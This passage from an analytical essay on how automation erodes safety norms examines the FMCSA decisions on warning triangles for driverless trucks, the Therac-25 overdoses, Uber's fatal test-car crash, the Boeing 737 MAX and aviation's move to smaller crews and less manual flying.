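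Automation can remove safeguards that were never written down as rules. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of Bainbridge's argument, found that cheap cloud computing let developers bypass company procedures and could make systems less dependable. A developer who once needed the purchasing department's consent to get a server could now rent one directly, which removed both the delay and a check that came with the purchase.

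### The case for relaxing

Safety norms take time and attention, and people who spend attention on a useless check have less for a useful one. Loosening norms can therefore help, though the theories so far treat it as a danger. In a study that Bainbridge cites, a system performed worse when a computer helped the operator, because the operator still made every decision and now also had to check the computer. Removing either the computer or the duty to check it might have improved performance.

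Some rules also never did what they were meant to do. The operator's log showed only that someone had written down numbers, and surveys of software teams cast doubt on the value of outside approval of changes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that procedures, training and automation treat variation in people's work as a defect, even though these measures would seldom succeed unless people adapted them. If so, a worker who departs from a procedure may be keeping the system safe. Replacing that worker with a machine could then make the system less safe, because the machine may follow the procedure without making the adjustments.

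Other rules guard against mistakes the new tool does not make. Limits on a truck driver's hours prevent accidents caused by tiredness, and software does not get tired. At Knight Capital, a second technician might have noticed that one of the eight servers lacked the new code. A program that installs the code on all eight and verifies each copy could remove that danger. It would not show whether the code was right, so a company needs to know which mistakes the second technician was there to catch before it drops that person.

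Delay can also do harm. Bainbridge writes that when a plant can fail within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. A rule that made the system wait for a person would then cause the accident it was meant to prevent. But she adds that if engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

Even someone who accepts all of this can agree to the test of an equivalent level of safety. Under that test, an organization can replace an old rule with a new arrangement that is at least as safe, even if it isn't perfect.

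### Warning triangles and driverless trucks

A dispute over driverless trucks in the United States shows how hard this test can be to apply. When a truck stops on a highway, its driver must turn on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, at fixed points in front of and behind it. A truck with nobody on board cannot set these out, so the self-driving vehicle developers Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, to let such trucks use flashing amber lights on the cab instead.

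By law, the agency may grant an exemption only if it would probably be at least as safe as the rule, and the applicant must supply the evidence. The agency refused the companies' request in December 2024. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) reviews the two studies the companies had submitted. Waymo had paid for a test with 48 drivers on a track in Virginia, and Aurora had recorded how more than 7,000 vehicles passed a stopped truck on a Texas interstate.

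Aurora's overall result slightly favored the lights, but more drivers responded to triangles in five of the eight combinations of road shape and time of day. On the Virginia track, 9 of 12 drivers noticed a truck with lights after a curve in daylight, while all 12 noticed one with triangles. That gap could be chance, but the companies had to show that the lights were as good as triangles, and the study was too small to show that. People switched on the lights in both studies, so neither showed that a driverless truck would do so itself. The companies also wanted every operator of driverless trucks in the country to be allowed to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness".

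Neither study measured how drivers react to a stopped truck with no warning device. The agency counted this against the lights, because drivers might have responded to the truck itself rather than the lights. Without that comparison, it is also unclear how much the triangles help, but they were already required, so nobody had to defend them.

Truck Drivers US reports that Aurora sued over the refusal and planned to drop the suit when the agency granted a waiver in October 2025. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025) allowed the lights for three months at a time, and the waiver was renewable unless Aurora broke the conditions or the agency found a safety deficiency. Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the company reported that 34 trucks had covered more than 500,000 miles in the first three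 months, with no collision while a truck was stopped with its lights flashing.

The mileage is mostly irrelevant because the lights matter only when a truck has stopped. They had been on for almost ten hours in total. By the same calculation as for the shuttle flights, ten hours without a crash cannot rule out a rate of about one crash every three hours. The true rate is surely much lower, but the record from those months does not show that the lights work as well as triangles.

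The agency granted the exemption in October 2026, which self-driving truck companies welcomed and truckers criticized, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) lists the conditions. The lights must meet brightness standards, have redundant power and come on within five minutes. Operators must file annual reports and notify the agency of certain crashes within five days. An association of independent truckers objected that the evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, lighting, traffic and road. The agency found that the earlier studies and test data, together with the new conditions, ensured at least equivalent safety.

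The conditions address the agency's complaints about vague equipment and missing oversight, but they do less about the weak studies, because Aurora had resubmitted the same two. The decision may still be right, since the lights can come on at once and nobody has to walk into traffic. Waabi, another self-driving truck company, had called placing triangles "extremely dangerous" for drivers. In 2024 the agency gave little weight to the benefit of keeping drivers out of traffic, because the companies had asked only about trucks without a driver or with one on board for testing. In 2026 it cited that benefit in favor of the exemption.

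### Who should have to prove it

It makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to drop a safeguard, because they usually gain from the change and hold most of the data, while other people carry much of the risk. The night before Challenger's launch, the burden fell instead on the engineers who wanted to postpone it.

If only changes need proof, a useless or dangerous rule can survive indefinitely because nobody tested it. Defenders of an old rule should at least be able to name the harm it prevents and give some reason to think it works. A limited trial can make proof practical to obtain, provided that the organization counts the right events and can reverse the change. The truck waiver had an expiry date and required crash reports, which made it a better way to learn than a permanent exemption based on the 2022 studies. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a database,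 the trial has to take place on a copy.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An organization that finds a norm has weakened needs to know why, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. More training would not have given Amazon's engineers a second approver if the procedure did not require one. The best clues are often when the norm changed and who changed it, which are easier to establish than anyone's motives.

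The predictions below are inferences from the theories, and a single case can fit more than one row. Grigorev let the agent apply its own plans to save effort, which fits production pressure even though he was his own boss. He then approved "destroy" late in a long evening, when tiredness may have affected his attention. Risk compensation has no separate row because it works through production pressure, once a safety gain has made room to produce more.

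| Explanation | When the norm loosens | Who loosens it | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual acceptance | In small steps, each after a known problem has done no harm | The working group and its reviewers, usually by agreement | A return to the original limit, with a tested technical reason for any later change |
| Production pressure | Near deadlines, after budget cuts or when a competitor moves ahead | Managers who set the targets and staff who try to meet them | More time or money, or a safety reviewer whom the schedule cannot overrule |
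| Limits of attention | During long quiet watches or long runs of similar requests, even without a deadline | Nobody by decision; careful people lapse too | Fewer and better-chosen checks, reliable alarms and regular hands-on practice |
| Rules that do not reach the tool | On the tool's first day, before it has any record of success | Nobody; the authors of the rule did not foresee the tool | A rewritten rule that states how it applies to the tool |
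| Justified revision | After tests of the replacement, and before wide use | A named person with the authority to change the rule, in writing | Nothing, unless new evidence shows that the replacement is less safe; then the old rule returns |

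## Accident investigations: Therac-25, Uber's test car and the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators can most easily establish who made a change and when after a disaster, because they can then obtain documents and question witnesses. Three well-documented cases involve a radiation machine, a self-driving test car and an airliner. People died in all three, after an organization had introduced new automation and dropped or weakened an older safeguard.

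### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that treated shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. The machine made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than the electron mode did. A turntable rotated the target and filter into the beam for X-rays, or magnets that spread out the beam for electrons. If the X-ray current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

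Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with interlocks, electromechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. The Therac-20, an earlier model that AECL had developed with a French company, had interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam. Its computer only added convenience to a machine that could work without one. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that AECL relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all the hardware. They had no access to the company's internal reasoning, but they describe a wider trend in which companies decided that hardware backups were not worth the expense or trusted software more than hardware.

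AECL analyzed the machine's safety in March 1983 but excluded programming errors because, it said, testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification. One programmer had written the software over several years, with little documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only that AECL show the machine to be substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. That requirement resembles the test of an equivalent level of safety, but AECL's analysis had excluded programming errors in the software that replaced the interlocks.

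Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. The first, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused five times during one treatment, each time indicating that it had delivered no dose. The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was standard practice. Such stoppages were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that signaled the turntable's position. It modified the switch arrangement and told hospitals that safety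 had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The Canadian regulator and a consultant to the hospital both wanted a separate device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one.

In early 1986 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a striped burn on a patient. AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital accepted this, partly because AECL had claimed a safety improvement of five orders of magnitude.

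### Eight seconds in Tyler, Texas

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She corrected it quickly, saw "beam ready" and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him, and he died five months later.

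AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not produce the message, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing fast. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them that the typing had to be fast.

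The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when parts of a program that run at the same time happen to act in an unlucky order. It worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" by mistake, filled in the other values and moved the cursor to the bottom line. One part of the program then marked the prescription as complete.
2. A second part read the prescription, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds.
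3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line.
4. The program should have checked for edits throughout this period. It checked only while a certain marker was on, and a coding error turned the marker off after the first of several short delays, so the program missed the change.
5. A third part, which controlled the turntable, did read the corrected prescription and moved the turntable to the electron position.
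6. The second part finished with the magnets, found the prescription marked complete and let the treatment go ahead. No step compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.
7. The operator saw a correct electron treatment on the screen. The beam came on with X-ray settings and the electron equipment in place.

The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the detectors, so the operator saw a low radiation reading after the patient had received far too much. Only fast typing triggered the fault, so it became more likely as operators grew more skilled. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident.

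AECL's first remedy was to have hospitals remove the cap from the "up" key and tape its contacts open. In January 1987, before the company had installed its permanent changes, a second patient in Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose. A different error caused this accident. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator had pressed a button at exactly that moment. In February the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine use. The approved repairs included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent monitor for the turntable.

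### The same fault in the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same error that killed two people in Tyler, Texas. Students at the University of Chicago trained on one of these machines. When a new class began, its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that beginners edited prescriptions in unusual ways and that some sequences of edits triggered the error. When that happened, the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from starting, so the error caused only blown fuses and tripped breakers.

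This is close to a controlled comparison, because both machines had the same programming error, but the Therac-20 had hardware protection and the Therac-25 had little. It strongly supports Leveson and Turner's advice to keep standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. The Therac-20's lack of injuries was poor evidence that its software was safe, since its protective circuits were stopping errors that nobody had traced. An organization that wants to remove a safeguard can learn from first checking how often it acts and why, which in Chicago would have meant investigating the blown fuses.

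### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A computer was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

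Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention. Without them, the cars lost both safeguards, and the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

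Uber had given up another safeguard, the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which shut off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Uber's own software braked less readily. When it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second, because Uber worried about violent stops for false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during that second but received no alert. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

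| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and starts the one-second wait | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
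| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this, because it trained operators on a closed course with dummies that imitated such pedestrians, but it left the operator to handle the hazard.

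That operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

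Uber already knew that some operators were breaking its ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The true number was probably higher, because managers seldom watched the video from inside the cars, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Uber relied partly on operators to report one another, but midway through this period it removed the second operator from its cars, the person best placed to report phone use.

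The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its own braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. A British testing organization, Thatcham Research, then re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people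 in each car and left Volvo's braking on. Before the crash, Uber had turned that braking off because of a real technical conflict with its own system. Its engineers resolved the conflict within nine months by moving their radar to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Two older protections, the regulator's independent check and the pilots' command of the aircraft, weakened as the 737 MAX's software became more powerful. This case is less clear-cut because Boeing did not remove any single device.

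When its rival Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of designing a new plane. According to Barkett and colleagues, this was faster and cheaper, and it let airlines avoid costly simulator training because the plane counted as a variant of the old one. The engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare occasions when the nose pitched steeply upward. During development, it gave the software more authority and made it depend on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and it assessed each change as acceptable.

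Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) produced much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of successful cooperation had led the agency to trust the company instead of checking its work. FAA managers also overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a Lion Air flight on 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash. The 737 MAX took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a newly fitted sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the part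 of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

The next day another crew flew the same plane out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

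The committee blamed the crashes on a combination of faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It found that production pressure and mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond also contributed. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* adds that, according to the investigators, Boeing concealed MCAS from pilots.

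Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules were defective, because a compliant model had crashed twice in less than five months. Following procedures had not prevented the crashes, just as it had not prevented the Challenger disaster at NASA.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". It rests on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, so its account of events is probably more dependable than how it assigns blame. Some critics blamed the airlines, and investigators did find that photographs supposed to document the sensor's installation at Lion Air showed a different plane. But the Lion Air pilots were experienced. The captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200.

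### The cases against the explanations

| Explanation | Therac-25 | Uber's test car | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual acceptance | Fits the response to malfunctions, but not the decision to omit interlocks | Poor fit; one decision withdrew the second operator | Partial fit; MCAS gained authority in steps |
| Production pressure | Possible, but AECL's internal records are not public | Good fit; Uber wanted more cars on the road | Good fit; Boeing was competing with Airbus |
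| Limits of attention | Partial fit; operators grew used to error messages | Good fit, although the operator also broke a clear rule | Poor fit; the pilots were fighting the controls |
| Rules that do not reach the tool | Good fit; the safety analysis left out programming errors | Partial fit; Arizona had few requirements for test cars with a person aboard | Partial fit; regulators certified the plane as a variant |
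| Justified revision | Poor fit; AECL did not show that the software was as safe as the interlocks | Partial fit; the tablet replaced only the note-taking | Poor fit; one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS |

Gradual acceptance, the explanation people most often take from the Challenger disaster, does not explain well why these companies dropped safeguards. AECL left out the interlocks before the Therac-25 had treated anyone, and Uber changed its crews within about two months. Boeing expanded MCAS during development, before the 737 MAX carried paying passengers, so its engineers could not have drawn reassurance from years of uneventful flights with the software, as NASA's did from launches with eroded seals. Barkett and colleagues nevertheless present the 737 MAX as a case of normalized deviance. Gradual acceptance better explains what happened later at AECL, where staff and operators had seen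 many harmless malfunctions and treated dangerous ones the same way.

The Uber case is also the one in which inattention is hardest to separate from misconduct. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That can be right even though the operator chose to stream a show and can be blamed for it. By February 2018 Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the rule and could expect others to do so, yet it kept testing with one person in each car, which depended on every operator following the rule.

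All three organizations relied on a person to catch the automation's mistakes but did not give that person the information needed to do so. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler saw an underdose on her screen. Uber's software detected an emergency one second before it sounded an alert. Pilots flying the 737 MAX did not know that MCAS existed, at least before the first crash.

### What investigations of disasters cannot show

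Accident investigators can often establish that a safeguard was missing and would have helped, but they can't tell how often organizations drop the same safeguard without harm, because they only study cases that ended in an accident.

The missing number matters. Let *D* stand for having dropped a safeguard and *A* for having an accident. The factor by which dropping it multiplies the risk is

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*A* | not *D*) = [P(*D* | *A*) / P(not *D* | *A*)] ÷ [P(*D*) / P(not *D*)].

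This ratio is the odds that an organization with an accident had dropped the safeguard, divided by the odds that any organization had. Suppose that 90 of every 100 organizations with accidents had dropped it, which gives odds of 9 to 1. If 90% of all organizations had also dropped it, the ratio is 1 and the safeguard made no difference. If only half had, the ratio is 9 and dropping the safeguard multiplied the risk by nine. The accident reports would be the same in both cases.

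We cannot estimate even the first of these odds from three cases that were chosen because a safeguard was missing. Leveson and Turner note that engineers were also replacing hardware safeguards with software in commercial aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Many of those systems may have worked well, and some may have become safer.

Even among the eleven Therac-25s, only four had known overdoses. At least one clinic without any, in Vancouver, had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. That might explain its better record, but with so few machines, luck could too. The absence of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety in medicine. According to a US government study cited by Leveson and Turner, the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals.

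Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, a later account of the Therac-25, that no authority ever officially investigated those accidents, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete. The cause of the first three overdoses remains uncertain. The NTSB had far better data on the Uber crash, including the car's position at every moment, but data from one crash can't show how much a second operator contributed to safety. Measuring that would require comparing crashes per mile in cars with one operator and cars with two, on similar roads.

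Investigations are better at showing whether a particular safeguard would have prevented a particular accident. The Therac-20 provides the strongest evidence, because it had the same fault as the Therac-25 but also had the protection. The tests of Volvo's brakes are the next strongest. The third pilot on the Lion Air flight is weaker evidence, since another off-duty pilot might not have recognized the problem. Even the strongest evidence covers only the accident that happened. Uber turned off Volvo's braking partly because its radar and Volvo's might misread each other's signals, and nobody knows how many crashes this interference might have caused if Uber had left both systems on.

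## Aviation's record: smaller crews, less manual flying, fewer accidents

Aviation has some of the data that accident investigations lack, because airlines and regulators count safe flights as well as crashes. It also has a long history of relaxing safety norms. Cockpit crews on large airliners have shrunk from three people to two, and pilots fly by hand much less than they used to.

Aviation relaxed its crew rules under conditions that most other fields lack. A regulator decides how many pilots an airliner needs, and a manufacturer that wants a smaller crew must first show that the crew can handle the work. Pilots also report near misses and errors that didn't cause accidents. By contrast, a software company usually needs no outside approval to let an AI agent skip code review. Aviation regulators can still trust a manufacturer too much, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

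### The flight engineer

The third person in the cockpit was usually a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. In 1948 US regulators required one on every transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Weight was only a rough guide to how much work the crew had to do, and in 1965 the FAA replaced the limit with a direct assessment of workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 two years later.

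Pilots' unions resisted smaller crews. United Airlines had to fly its 737s with three-person crews until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The dispute peaked after the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two pilots in 1980. President Reagan appointed a task force the next year, after an agreement with the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) averted a walkout, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported.

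The task force's three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days, held ten days of hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) set out both sides' arguments. ALPA wanted a third crew member to look for other aircraft and to help at busy moments or when a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with little to do gets bored and distracts the others. Individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

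The task force compiled its own list of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted 74 as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
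| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were mainly injuries in turbulence. Three-person crews had the lower accident rate in the last row, but their aircraft flew longer trips, so each hour of flight included fewer takeoffs and landings, when most accidents happen. The task force therefore gave more weight to the rates per departure.

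Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they compared different accidents and aircraft. The FAA had found a lower accident rate for two-person crews than for larger ones. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria more consistently, it excluded 50 accidents, and the rate for two-person crews became slightly, but not significantly, higher than the rate for larger crews.

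Incident reports gave ALPA some support. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. In 37% of the near misses that three-person crews spotted in time to take evasive action, the third person saw the other aircraft first. But one of the pilots might have seen it a moment later, and the reports were voluntary and unverified, so the task force did not rely on them.

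It concluded that the two kinds of crew had "statistically indistinguishable safety records", and therefore that two-person crews were at least as safe. The second claim does not follow from the first. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the two-person rate per departure runs from about half the three-person rate to about 1.4 times that rate.

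Approving two-person crews was probably right, but the accident figures alone could not prove it. The decision had other support. Two-person jets had already made more than 19 million departures, and the manufacturer had timed the crew's tasks on the DC-9-80 and compared the workload with that of earlier aircraft. The task force also asked the FAA to improve its tests for future aircraft, for example by bringing in working airline pilots and examining combinations of equipment failures.

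### Fewer accidents, many causes

The next generation of airliners, including the Boeing 757 and 767, went into service with two pilots, and flying kept getting safer. Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician, and a coauthor calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. In the United States, the fatality rate of commercial air travel fell by 83% over roughly the decade to 2007, according to the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The report came from a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers that studied cockpit automation for the FAA.

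These figures show that removing the flight engineer was not a disaster, but it may still have done some harm. If other improvements cut the accident rate by 90% while the loss of the third crew member raised it by 20%, the rate would still fall by 88%, and people would call the removal a success. Once nearly all new airliners had two-person crews, researchers also lost the comparison group they would need to detect such an effect.

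The same difficulty applies to automation as a whole. The working group credits the low accident rate to pilots' skill and to better aircraft systems, training, procedures and safety data. Some of the new systems took over pilots' work, while others added protection, such as warnings of high ground or of another aircraft on a collision course. An airline that bought a new airliner usually got both kinds at once, so a falling accident rate isn't enough to establish whether the autopilot made flying safer or whether the warnings more than made up for some harm it did.

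### Less practice at flying by hand

Manual flying declined without a review like the one for crew size. Airlines encouraged pilots to use the autopilot, and flight management computers took over much of the navigation. Pilots were still expected to be able to do both jobs themselves, but no authority had to decide how much practice they could safely lose.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by instruments without automation, but only two said they still practiced it at least sometimes with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. None practiced navigating by radio beacons without the computer.

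The researchers had each pilot arrive at an unfamiliar airport, approach the runway, then break off the landing and climb away, with different amounts of automation. A second pilot did routine tasks when asked but would not point out problems or suggest solutions. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or about something else.

The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well, though they had trouble with the climb after an abandoned landing. When flying by hand, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 14 of 64 cases. They did worse at navigating without the computer. Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and only one completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they made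 mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers then secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify a fault and made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots slowed down until they set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

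Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they let their minds drift. The results fit that explanation but can't establish it, because the same pilots might have been inattentive and poor at navigation before they used a computer. The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew by hand every day. It shows that experienced pilots had serious gaps in skills they seldom used, but not how much automation had caused those gaps.

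Air France Flight 447 had crashed on 1 June 2009 after a similar failure. Ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was on a break. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and neither recognized the stall in time to recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

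The 2013 working group found that investigators had cited manual-handling errors as a factor in more than 60% of the accident reports it reviewed. Pilots made such errors before automation too, so that figure doesn't show that their skills had declined. Almost every group of airline staff and trainers that the working group interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually measure these skills. Without those measurements, an airline cannot tell whether a new policy has weakened its pilots' manual flying.

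The group also counted the problems pilots handle on normal flights. Observers recorded an equipment malfunction on about 20% of flights, and only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had originally programmed it. Some of the malfunctions had no written procedure. Automation that handles an ordinary flight perfectly may therefore still need a person several times a week.

The group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practice manual flying and that training and tests cover it directly. An FAA advisory committee, ACT ARC, followed with detailed proposals, including *Recommendation 16-10* on how airlines should manage the flight path. Its *Recommendation 19-3* warned that systems which calculate and present information for pilots may erode skills as well. In November 2022 the FAA published an advisory circular on managing the flight path, which encourages airlines to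 let pilots practice flying by hand but does not require them to. An FAA report had raised the same concern in 1996.

The working group complained that regulators were sometimes reluctant to remove unnecessary requirements and took too long to approve new technology. It also noted that the low accident rate made it hard to justify the cost of new safety measures. A good safety record can therefore make it harder to remove outdated rules and to add useful ones.

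### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have since asked European regulators to consider a further reduction in crew size. European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise, the middle part of a flight, while the other slept. Flights with only one pilot on board might come later. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set "an equivalent or higher level of safety" as the condition for allowing one pilot to fly alone during the cruise.

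In 2023 an EASA official was optimistic, telling AviTrader (2023) that the most advanced airliners, such as the Airbus A350, would be suitable for solo flying in cruise. The agency had already commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centers to examine the idea. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They based this on published research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and gave several reasons:

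- A second pilot notices that a colleague has become incapacitated in about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation study. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is confused or drowsy rather than unconscious.
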